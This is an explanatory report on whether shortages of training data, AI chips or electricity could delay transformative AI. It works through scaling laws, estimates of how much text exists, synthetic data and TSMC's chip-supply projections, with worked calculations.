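# How Shortages of Data, Chips or Electricity Could Delay Transformative AI, and What That Would Mean for Energy and Climate Work

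## What it means for a shortage to delay transformative AI

Companies need large amounts of text and other data, specialized chips, and electricity to build their most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they have used more of all three every year. According to *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report by the research institute Epoch AI, the computation used to build the largest systems has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If data, chips or electricity run short before AI has transformed the economy, that transformation may come later than it would if the trend continued.

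### The event whose date might move

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that sets off a change at least as large as the one that farming or industrialization brought. He added a more detailed version, which an AI system can meet in any of three ways:

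- It could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages, at a cost in the range of human pay.
- It could itself be the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Transformative AI is mostly a looser standard than artificial general intelligence, which is a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. A system with large gaps in its abilities would still qualify if it sped up science enough.

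In another respect the standard is very demanding, more so than most people who encounter the definition realize, as Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and they changed much more after the industrial revolution than they did with the Black Death or the two world wars. A profitable product that hundreds of millions of people use falls well short of a change of that size.

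The definition of transformative AI remains vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists four definitions then in use and describes all of them as somewhat ambiguous. This is only partly a problem for estimating a delay, because the same definition applies to the date with the shortage and the date without it. But a more demanding definition usually produces a longer delay, and the arithmetic below shows why.

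### How developers train and run a model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a computer feeds the model text in units called tokens (about three quarters of an English word each). The model predicts the next token, and the computer adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by the company's chief scientist, describes building a large computer, pretraining a predictor on a large dataset, and then drawing out its abilities with other techniques. These include finetuning (more training on chosen examples) and reinforcement learning (rewarding attempts that succeed).

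Inference is running the finished model to answer requests or do tasks. A developer pays for a training run once, and for inference every time somebody uses the model. AI's electricity use is split roughly equally among training, experiments and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*. Inference matters here because Karnofsky's test about jobs and wages concerns work done at a competitive cost. A company might train a capable enough model but lack the chips and power to run enough copies of it, and the transformation would still be late.

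### Why more compute and data have given better models

Researchers measure a model's prediction error on text as its loss, and lower is better. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because language is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for too small a model, and the third is for too little data. Training compute, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), is about 6 × N × D. Formulas like this are called scaling laws.

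Training is compute-optimal when it divides a fixed amount of compute between model size and data in the way that gives the lowest loss. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so 100 times the compute calls for about 10 times the data. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks.

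Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the constants in the original formula implied a ratio of about 70 and were wrong because the fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected fit gives about 20 again. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives why the ratio stays nearly constant as models grow, which is that the fitted exponents α and β are almost equal.

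The corrected constants allow a small calculation of what a data shortage would cost. The last column gives the loss above the floor E.

| Case | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss above floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9×10²³ | 0.157 |
| 100 times the compute, data grows too | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9×10²⁵ | 0.069 |
| 100 times the compute, no new data | 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9×10²⁵ | 0.092 |
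| Unlimited compute, no new data | unlimited | 1.4 trillion | unlimited | 0.075 |

If the data stays at 1.4 trillion tokens, no number of chips can bring the loss down to 0.069. Data is then the binding limit, the resource whose shortage limits the rate of progress. The figures are rough because they extrapolate far beyond the models used to fit the formula, the standard error on B is more than half of B, and the formula assumes that the model reads each token only once.

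Developers often depart from the 20-to-1 ratio on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a small model trained on far more data than the ratio suggests is cheap to run. The developer uses more data in training and then needs fewer chips and less power for inference. A shortage of one input therefore changes companies' demand for the others.

Lower loss is only useful if it brings new abilities, and that link is less reliable. According to Epoch AI's 2025 report, performance on a task tends to keep improving predictably once it begins to improve with scale, but this pattern can't be used to work out how much more compute general intelligence would need.

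### From text, wafer and power plant to a finished model

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is an example of what training a model requires. The data comes from web pages, books and code, which developers filter and split into tokens. Dividing the model's 4×10²⁵ FLOP of training compute by six times its 405 billion parameters gives roughly 16 trillion tokens.

The chips begin as wafers, thin discs of silicon on which a factory prints many processors at once. Advanced packaging then joins each processor to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds it data. According to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, packaging and memory were the constraints on chip output in 2024. Meta ran 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 72 days at what works out to about 40% of their rated speed.

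Those chips also need a building with cooling, a grid connection and a power plant to supply it. An H100 draws 700 watts by itself, or about 1,700 watts at peak with supporting equipment and cooling, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, 16,000 chips need 27 megawatts, a small load compared with those of large data centers. Epoch AI expected a training run in 2030 to need about 6 gigawatts if growth stayed on trend, six times the output of a large nuclear reactor.

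A break anywhere in this chain delays the model, because a data center needs both power and packaged chips to operate.

### Delay, ceilings and slower growth

The delay from a shortage is the time between when transformative AI would have arrived without the shortage and when it actually arrives. Nobody will observe the first date, so every estimate of the delay relies on a forecast of a world without the shortage. The delay may differ from the length of the shortage. Two years of scarce chips might delay transformative AI by two years, by a few months if developers catch up afterwards, or not at all if chips were not what limited progress.

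A shortage can stop growth at a ceiling or only slow it. Suppose a milestone needs 1,000 times the compute of today's largest training run, with methods held fixed. If compute grows fourfold a year, the milestone arrives in five years. If a shortage cuts growth to twofold a year after year three, it arrives in year seven, a delay of two years. The same shortage delays a milestone that needs a million times today's compute by seven years, from year ten to year seventeen, because more of the required growth comes after the slowdown begins. If the shortage instead stopped growth at 64 times today's compute, the level reached in year three, neither milestone could be reached without better methods.

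*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the delay that slower growth in compute would cause. It measures progress by the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete, counted in human working time. Using OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, it projects that systems will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the projected delay is seven years.

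These long delays depend on the model's assumption that better algorithms come from experiments that themselves use compute, so scarce chips slow research as well as training runs. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI methods ever faster without needing more chips. If something like that happened, a compute shortage would cause a much shorter delay.

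### When a shortage causes a real delay

Three conditions have to hold together.

**Current resources are not enough to reach the needed capability.** If today's data and chips were already enough to train transformative AI, and only a better method were missing, a shortage would do little to delay training, though it could still slow experiments and inference. Nobody knows how much compute the capability needs, so an estimate should include the probability that this condition holds. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that the probability is one.

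**The scarce input must have no adequate substitute.** Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* lists several ways around a shortage. Synthetic data (training data that AI models generate) could replace human text, solar panels with batteries or off-grid gas could replace grid power, and training could be spread over several data centers where one site cannot get enough electricity. If a substitute is partial or expensive, the shortage can slow growth instead of stopping it. The main substitute for chips is algorithmic progress, which Whitfill and colleagues estimate at about 3.5-fold a year. Under their assumptions, that progress would slow just when chips ran short.

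**The shortage lasts longer than it takes to build more supply.** Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a developer willing to pay could expand power supply within three to five years of deciding to. A company that orders in 2026 for a need in 2030 may therefore lose little or no time, even if supply is tight today. One that discovers the need in 2029 would wait until 2032 or later. Comparing future demand with present supply is a common mistake, but it is also a mistake to assume that construction will close every gap. Epoch AI projected that the power demand of frontier AI would grow about 2.1-fold a year. At that rate, demand would grow about 19-fold over four years of construction, so a plant sized for demand when it was ordered would meet about a twentieth of demand when it opened.

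A deliberate pause would also delay transformative AI, but it is not a shortage. OpenAI's essay, for instance, proposes common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. Building more power plants or chip factories would not shorten such a pause. Slow approval of a grid connection does count as a shortage, because the approval rules were not written to hold AI back.

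### Where AI stood in autumn 2026

AI progress had not stalled by late 2026, and on one measure it had sped up sharply. In November OpenAI published the loss (also called log-perplexity) of its models since GPT-3.5 on a private collection of its own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since dropped below 0.8. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities. Raschka (2026) took the data as support for the view in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

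This measure comes from one company and covers one kind of text, and a larger share of code in the training data could explain part of the drop. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to AI automating its own development. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who thinks that gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. If that is right, a chip shortage might cause a shorter delay than we would estimate from the trend in raw compute.

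Models' abilities changed along with their loss. OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between November 9 and 18, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The computing power of the chips sold each quarter was also still growing about 2.5-fold a year, based on figures in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

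AI use was also growing, though unevenly, but its effects are still far from a second industrial revolution. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that weekly requests to the company's largest reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active business user between April 20 and November 22, compared with 1.4-fold for all requests. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the most expensive models already cost more than many tasks can justify, and that AI's effect is far from evenly spread across the economy.

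## Estimating when training data runs short

An estimate of when training data will run short has five steps:

1. Estimate how much text exists.
2. Subtract the text that is too poor to help or that developers can't get.
3. Add back what a model gains from reading the same text more than once.
4. Convert the total into the largest training run it can support.
5. Compare that run with the trend in training compute to get a year.

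The choice made at step 2 moves the answer most, and published estimates differ there by more than a factor of ten.

### Counting the text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later updated with figures for 2024) uses Google's search index as a stand-in for the public web. It multiplies the number of pages (about 250 billion) by the plain text on an average page (7,000 bytes) and divides by four bytes per token. These central values give about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allows for uncertainty in each number gives about 510 trillion, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of that spread comes from the page count, which could be from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

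Two other figures give lower and upper bounds for the estimate. Villalobos and colleagues put Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages that most open datasets draw on, at about 130 trillion tokens. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives a similar figure of at least 100 trillion. The upper bound is 3,100 trillion tokens, which Villalobos and colleagues reached by estimating how much text people upload each year and adding up the years. It includes pages that no search engine can reach.

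The stock of data grows so slowly that its growth barely affects estimates of when data will run short. Villalobos and colleagues assumed the stock grows 0% to 10% a year, while training datasets had been growing 2.4-fold a year.

### Discounting for quality and access

Much of the web is spam, boilerplate or near-copies. Villalobos and colleagues looked at how much text researchers discard when they filter for the best results, and concluded that developers can use 10% to 40% of web text after removing duplicates.

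Stricter filters leave far less text. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one widely used research dataset keeps only 2.4% of a raw pool of 280 trillion tokens, or about 6.7 trillion. Some of that reduction comes from removing duplicates, so the percentage isn't directly comparable with the 10% to 40% range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise puts high-quality public text at about 10 trillion tokens and says training datasets are already approaching that limit.

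A small experiment by Jha and colleagues bears on whether the supply is 10 trillion tokens or more than 100 trillion. They trained some models on one pass through unfiltered text and others on 32 passes through strictly filtered text, and the single pass gave better results. They think a moderately strict filter would probably beat both. The 10 trillion figure is therefore better read as the point where additional text starts to get worse than as the point where text runs out.

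Copyright could also reduce the supply of training data, though in 2024 Epoch AI expected it to have little effect on the total volume. Courts had not settled whether training counts as fair use, individual authors would struggle to prove that a dataset contained their work, and publishers such as The Atlantic and Vox Media had already licensed their work to OpenAI. Epoch AI expected a larger loss among books and reputable news, which are some of the best text available.

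If courts limited developers to public-domain and openly licensed text, data would run short immediately, and the length of the shortage would depend on how fast developers could buy licenses. The Common Pile, a dataset of such text, contains 8 terabytes, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*. It replaced the Pile, an open dataset that went offline after criticism that it included copyrighted books. At four bytes per token, the Common Pile contains about 2 trillion tokens, an eighth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

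Private text could delay a shortage by about a year and a half, according to Villalobos and colleagues, who estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and messaging apps such as WhatsApp each hold around a quadrillion tokens. They doubt that developers will get much of it. Training on private messages would be a grave breach of privacy, social media posts are probably worse training text than web pages, and competing companies control the different collections.

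### Allowing for repeated use

A developer can train on the same text several times, and each full pass is called an epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that up to four passes are close to lossless and that the gains then diminish rapidly, as summarized by Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, set out the formula behind that result:

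D_eff = U × [1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* is a fitted constant. D_eff is the amount of unrepeated text that would have improved the model as much. D_eff never exceeds U × (1 + R\*), however many passes the developer makes.

Villalobos and colleagues put that ceiling at 3 to 15 times the amount of unique text. Four passes over the same text are worth as much as one pass over 2.6 times as much unique text if the ceiling is 3, and 3.7 times as much if it is 15. They then lowered the top of the range to 5, because getting near 15 would take far more than the one to four passes developers typically make.

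At the geometric midpoints of the two ranges, a fifth of the text is usable and repetition makes it count almost four times. This turns 510 trillion tokens into about 400 trillion, the effective stock that Villalobos and colleagues use. The two adjustments nearly cancel, so an estimate that skips both is about right by luck, but applying only one of them makes it wrong by a factor of four or five.

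### Converting tokens into compute and a year

At the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 500 trillion tokens would train a model with 25 trillion parameters. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training it would take:

6 × (25 × 10¹²) × (500 × 10¹²) = 7.5×10²⁸ FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B used 4×10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, so this run would use 1,875 times as much compute. Compute that grows fourfold a year increases by a factor of 1,024 in five years and 4,096 in six, so the trend reaches the limit in 2029 or 2030.

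Compute rises with the square of the data in this calculation, because a developer with more text also trains a larger model. Twice the text supports four times the compute, which is one year of growth, so each doubling or halving of the stock of text moves the estimated date by a year.

| Assumption | Tokens | Largest run (FLOP) | Years after 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indexed web, no adjustments | 500 trillion | 7.5×10²⁸ | 5.4 |
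| Effective stock | 400 trillion | 4.8×10²⁸ | 5.1 |
| Low estimate of the indexed web | 130 trillion | 5.1×10²⁷ | 3.5 |
| High estimate of the indexed web | 2,100 trillion | 1.3×10³⁰ | 7.5 |
| High-quality text only, four passes | 40 trillion | 4.8×10²⁶ | 1.8 |
| Common Pile only, four passes | 8 trillion | 1.9×10²⁵ | already passed |

The last two rows count four passes as four times the text, which slightly overstates the supply. Even so, someone who counts only high-quality text would conclude that developers ran short in 2026.

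Villalobos and colleagues estimate a median date of 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032, somewhat earlier than the 2029 or 2030 calculated above. They gave equal weight to two projections of demand. One is based on compute, like the calculation above, and the other assumes that datasets keep growing at their historical rate of 2.4-fold a year, from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024. At a fixed 20 tokens per parameter, that growth would require compute to grow 5.8-fold a year, so the historical projection reaches the limit sooner. If developers train small models on five times the usual tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run, the shortage arrives about a year earlier.

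The forecast period has now begun, so the forecast can be partly checked. For 2026, the historical trend implies a dataset of about 58 trillion tokens and the compute trend about 46 trillion. Both are under a sixth of the effective stock, so under the central forecast the data would not have run out yet. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* gives 20 trillion tokens as the top of the typical range, which is below both projections. But this is a weak test, because the companies with the largest models often don't publish the size of their datasets.

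This forecast is easy to misquote. For example, *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an estimate that datasets would match the stock in 2026, which is only the early end of the range.

### Why sparse models may reach the limit sooner

The 20-to-1 ratio comes from dense models, which use all of their parameters on every token. Developers have largely moved to a sparse design called a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small networks (the experts), and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The largest model Jha and colleagues trained has 8.5 billion parameters but uses only 1 billion of them on each token.

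Training compute depends on the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens, so if the best design for a given amount of compute has fewer active parameters, it trains on more tokens. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) found that the best design shifts this way as the number of experts rises. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) reports that the best ratio of tokens to active parameters rises with the number of experts at every compute budget. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), greater sparsity also lowered the best number of active parameters at all five budgets examined.

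Suppose a very sparse model does best at 120 tokens per active parameter, six times the dense ratio. Then 500 trillion tokens are enough for a training run of only 1.25×10²⁸ FLOP, and training compute growing on trend reaches that level in 4.1 years instead of 5.4.

Reaching the data limit earlier does not have to mean having a less capable model at that point, because sparse models reach a lower loss with the same compute. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* describes a sparse model with 0.85 billion active parameters that matched a dense model of 6.1 billion while using less than a seventh of the compute. A developer who is short of text can also choose a less sparse model and use more compute, in which case the data shortage increases demand for chips.

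Sparse models also get less out of repeated text than dense models do. Jha and colleagues held the total number of training tokens fixed and varied how many were unique. Dense models with 80 million parameters could repeat the data about eight times with little harm. Sparse models with the same number of active parameters began to get worse at four repetitions, and by 32 they were much worse than the dense ones. The cause is overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Hiding random parts of the model's output during training helped so much that sparse models regained their lead even beyond 64 repetitions, but no method the team tried worked as well as new text.

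### Experiments on getting more from scarce text

The four-pass rule came from ordinary training methods, and researchers have since looked for methods designed for scarce data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model they could train on only 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute.

Ordinary training soon hit a limit, because more passes over the text and more parameters both eventually raised the loss. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Kim and colleagues fixed this with much stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters toward zero and discourages memorization. For the largest models, the best value was 30 times the standard one. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which lowered the loss further. Ordinary training would have needed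 5.17 times as much text to match the combined methods.

Running many models and averaging their outputs takes a lot of computing power, so Kim and colleagues trained a single small model to imitate eight of them. It kept 83% of the gain from averaging. With their methods, training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text also gave better results than ordinary training on 73 billion.

If the factor of 5.17 held for the largest models, it would delay a shortage by more than two years under the doubling rule. However, the factor comes from comparing the losses that each method would approach with infinitely many, infinitely large models. Those losses come from fitted curves, and no model has reached them.

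Studies in 2026 have supported the general approach and shown some of its costs:

- Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models and found that each extra pass does more damage than the one before, especially in large models. With 500 million unique tokens and a fixed compute budget, their formula called for 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The formula of Muennighoff and colleagues called for 950 million parameters and seven passes, and the resulting model was clearly worse.
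- Baron and colleagues found that under earlier methods more compute could actually make the result worse. By adjusting the training settings to the size of the model and averaging several models, they got steady gains from compute and cut perplexity (a restatement of loss) by 14%.
- Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, had models predict from partly hidden text as well as from complete text. They estimate that this is worth about 1.3 times as much unique data, on top of strong weight decay.
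- Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, processed fewer examples at a time. The best number of passes rose from 8 to 20 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 40 to 112 for one with 153 million.

All of these experiments are far smaller than a leading model's training run. The last column below compares each with the roughly 16 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

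| Study | Most unique text | How many times more Llama 3.1 405B used |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues (main experiments) | 200 million tokens | 80,000 |
| Baron and colleagues | 400 million | 40,000 |
| Xu and colleagues | 400 million | 40,000 |
| Min | 3 billion | 5,300 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 6 billion | 2,700 |

Kim and colleagues predict that their savings will persist with more data, but nobody has shown this at close to frontier scale. Min's work suggests a practical obstacle, which is that training on small batches of examples takes many more steps, and these have to run one after another. Min extrapolates that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens could need over 20 years of training to get close to the best result. A developer who wanted to finish sooner would use larger batches and lose part of the gain.

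For now, it seems reasonable to assume that these methods add about one doubling of the stock, or one year, beyond the allowance for ordinary repetition. A successful test on a trillion tokens would justify a higher estimate.

### Images and video

Developers already train models on pictures and speech as well as text. Epoch AI estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, which would add roughly 400 trillion tokens if each image or second of video counts as 22 tokens. It thought images and video might each contribute as much as text, which would triple the data and allow a training run about ten times larger. If training runs keep growing fourfold a year, they will grow tenfold in a little under two years.

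Estimates of the amount of image and video data vary widely. Villalobos and colleagues put images at 300 trillion tokens and video at 1,350 trillion, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 1,000 trillion to 10,000 trillion for video. Much of the uncertainty comes from how images and video are converted into tokens. Some models turn an image into 1,024 tokens, while an efficient encoder needs only 32, so one estimate can count the same picture as 32 times as much data as another.

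A larger token count is only useful here if training on video makes a model better at tasks it would otherwise have learned from text. Epoch AI cites some evidence that training on one type of data can help with another, from research in which a model trained on both speech and text did better than models trained on either alone. But there has been little research on this kind of transfer, and Epoch AI did not think it could conclude that it would be useful. Villalobos and colleagues judged that images and video would not be enough to prevent a shortage. Video is more certain to help with visual tasks, such as operating a web browser.

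### Synthetic data and model collapse

AI models can produce text in almost any quantity. Villalobos and colleagues write that OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. The difficulty is producing text from which a new model can learn something its predecessor hadn't learned.

Epoch AI argues that this is possible because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A developer can have a model write many solutions to a programming problem, run them all, and keep those that pass the tests. A model can also spend longer reasoning about each answer. Epoch AI estimated that using ten times the compute per answer gives answers as good as those from a model trained with ten times the compute. A new, larger model could then learn from these better answers. Generating them would take about as much compute as training the new model,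 doubling the total. Epoch AI called this very speculative because nobody had shown that it works for pretraining a leading model.

The main risk is model collapse. A model reproduces its training data imperfectly and loses some of its variety. If the next model trains on that output, it loses more, and after several generations the text becomes uniform and unrealistic. Villalobos and colleagues cite studies of this effect, and others in which mixing human and synthetic text reduced it. A developer who runs out of new human text can still mix in the old text, so the milder results are probably more relevant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places the danger mainly in areas where answers are hard or impossible to check, such as creative writing and strategic planning.

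Stern and colleagues tested another kind of synthetic data, made by simple programs instead of language models. They trained models first on patterns such as nested brackets and then on ordinary text. With total compute held equal, this never beat training on ordinary text alone. Even with only 100 million tokens of real text, repeating it worked better than using any of the synthetic patterns. The result weakens the case for this kind of synthetic data, but they don't take it as evidence against synthetic data in general, and it doesn't directly show whether text written by capable models would help.

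### Training on tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning can improve a model with much less human text when a program can score the answers. AlphaZero learned board games only by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems from synthetic data alone. According to Epoch AI, DeepMind used about 100 times more compute to simulate games for an earlier system, AlphaGo Zero, than to train its network. When this approach works, chips and electricity limit progress instead of data.

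The first of two doubts about how far this training can go is that it may only make a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Researchers can test this by giving the original model hundreds of attempts at each problem. If it eventually solves as many problems as the trained model, the training has not added much. The new results on open mathematical problems that OpenAI reported in 2026 weaken this doubt for mathematics, though better pretraining probably contributed too.

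The other doubt is about work that no program can score. A program can quickly check a proof or a piece of code, but a business strategy may take years to prove right or wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes research on using separate AI models to check such work. Its success matters a great deal for transformative AI, because most paid work has no scoring program.

These alternatives make it unlikely that progress would stop when the text runs out. Villalobos and colleagues expect developers to overcome the shortage, partly because training methods keep improving, in part by using data better. In 2023, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall the growth of AI systems. The date from the five steps is therefore best treated as the time when developers would have to rely on substitutes, with a separate probability that the substitutes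 fall short.

### Signs that data is already short

Repeating training data doesn't alone show that a developer is short of text. Jha and colleagues note that when OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, it made 3.4 passes through Wikipedia but less than one full pass through its web text. Better evidence would be a developer repeating its general web text many more than four times, since by then each further pass is worth much less than new text.

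Changes in how companies train models would be stronger evidence of a shortage. A developer with plenty of text has little reason to choose denser models or use compute to average several models. If leading companies adopt these methods for their largest runs, they are probably using compute to make up for a lack of data. A rising price for text would also suggest a shortage. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people writing full time could produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. If companies spent even a small fraction of that on new general-purpose writing, it would suggest that cheaper substitutes were failing.

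A data shortage should also slow progress unevenly. Models would keep improving at mathematics and programming, where developers can generate and check new training data, but would improve more slowly at work that depends on broad reading. Loss on ordinary prose would fall less with each increase in compute.

The evidence in late 2026 is mixed. Lovelace and colleagues write that data is already the bottleneck, citing leading training methods that filter aggressively and repeat selected text. The faster fall in OpenAI's loss on its own code is evidence against a shortage. But synthetic data works best for code, so other kinds of text could still be running short. Most likely, the best text is scarce while lower-quality text remains plentiful. A similar series of losses on ordinary prose would help to test that.

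## Estimating how many AI chips can be made

Most ways of stretching scarce text use more computing power, so a data shortage makes developers want more chips. Chips can also run short, because several companies have to work in sequence to make one, and total output grows only as fast as the slowest step. Forecasters have to find that step, project its growth, and then work out how much computing power one developer could gather for a single training run.

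### From lithography tool to working server

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most AI chips, and all except Huawei rely on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to produce theirs. Designing a chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an overview from the policy institute IAPS.

TSMC's factories, called fabs, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print circuit features smaller than a virus. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains. Each processor on a wafer is called a die. Some dies have defects, so output depends on both the number of wafers and the yield (the percentage of dies that work).

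SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS, places the memory and processor side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them.

The table shows the three components that have limited output. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI, and the growth rate for wafers covers all of TSMC's production.

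| Component | Main makers | Growth in supply | Used by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon in 2025 | Production stage before shipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | TSMC (about 90%) | about 8% a year, 2014 to 2023 | about 12% | 16 weeks |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | $18 billion in 2024, $35 billion in 2025 | over 90% | at least 8 weeks |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025 | over 90% | 8 weeks |

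TSMC's packaging capacity grew faster than the company had planned. In 2024 TSMC was aiming for growth of about 60% a year through 2026, but capacity rose 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025, based on the midpoint of each range. The HBM figures are in dollars, so some of the HBM growth may reflect higher prices.

A finished chip still has to go into a server, and the server into a data center. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that this took about three months from delivery, and by late 2025 it said "within weeks". With a three-month wait, a die that TSMC fabricates in January may not be in use until about August.

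### How long new capacity takes

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a major upgrade to an existing fab takes about two years. ASML needs 12 to 18 months to deliver the equipment, and the fab then has to install it and raise chip yields.

A new leading-edge fab takes four to five years to plan, permit and build. TSMC expected construction in Arizona to take about three years, and American fabs built between 2010 and 2020 took an average of about two and a half years to construct. Federal environmental reviews averaged around four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch AI expected them to be less of an obstacle now.

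These lead times already limit how much chip production can grow by 2030. A company that decides in late 2026 to build a new fab would first reach full output between late 2030 and late 2031. Upgrading an existing fab could still help if the company decides by about mid-2027, because chips that have to be running at the start of 2030 need to leave the fab by mid-2029. Packaging plants seem quicker to expand, judging by TSMC's growth since 2023, although they too need complex equipment from many suppliers and specially trained staff.

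### Epoch AI's 2024 projection for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI projected how large a training run the chip supply could support in 2030. It made five main assumptions:

1. **Growth in production.** The number of AI processor dies grows 30% to 100% a year. TSMC had forecast 50% annual growth in demand for AI servers, which Epoch AI cut to about 35% because prices were rising too. AMD's forecast implied about 60%, and packaging capacity had recently grown 30% to 100% a year.
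2. **Wafers.** Leading-edge wafer output grows 5% to 20% a year, and about a fifth of the wafers go to data center chips.
3. **One developer's share.** A single developer controls 10% to 40% of the world's AI chips. Meta had reportedly bought a quarter of the H100s shipped to major companies in 2023.
4. **Use for training.** The developer uses 80% of its chips to train new models. This follows if running a model takes about as much compute as training it did, and the next model needs four times as much.
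5. **Length of the run.** Training lasts two to nine months.

Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the number an Nvidia H100 can do. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The projection gave one developer 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents for training, enough for a run of 1×10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ FLOP. The median was 100 million and 9×10²⁹ FLOP. A short calculation comes out close to the median. An H100 can do 2×10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, Meta reached about 40% of rated speed with Llama 3.1, and a run in the middle of the assumed range lasts a little over four months, or 1.1×10⁷ seconds:

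(100 × 10⁶) × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (1.1 × 10⁷) = 8.8×10²⁹ FLOP

If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the largest run in 2030 would use about 2×10²⁹ FLOP. The median estimate of chip supply would allow a run 4.5 times as large, which is only about one more year of growth. The low end of the range would fall short by half a year of growth.

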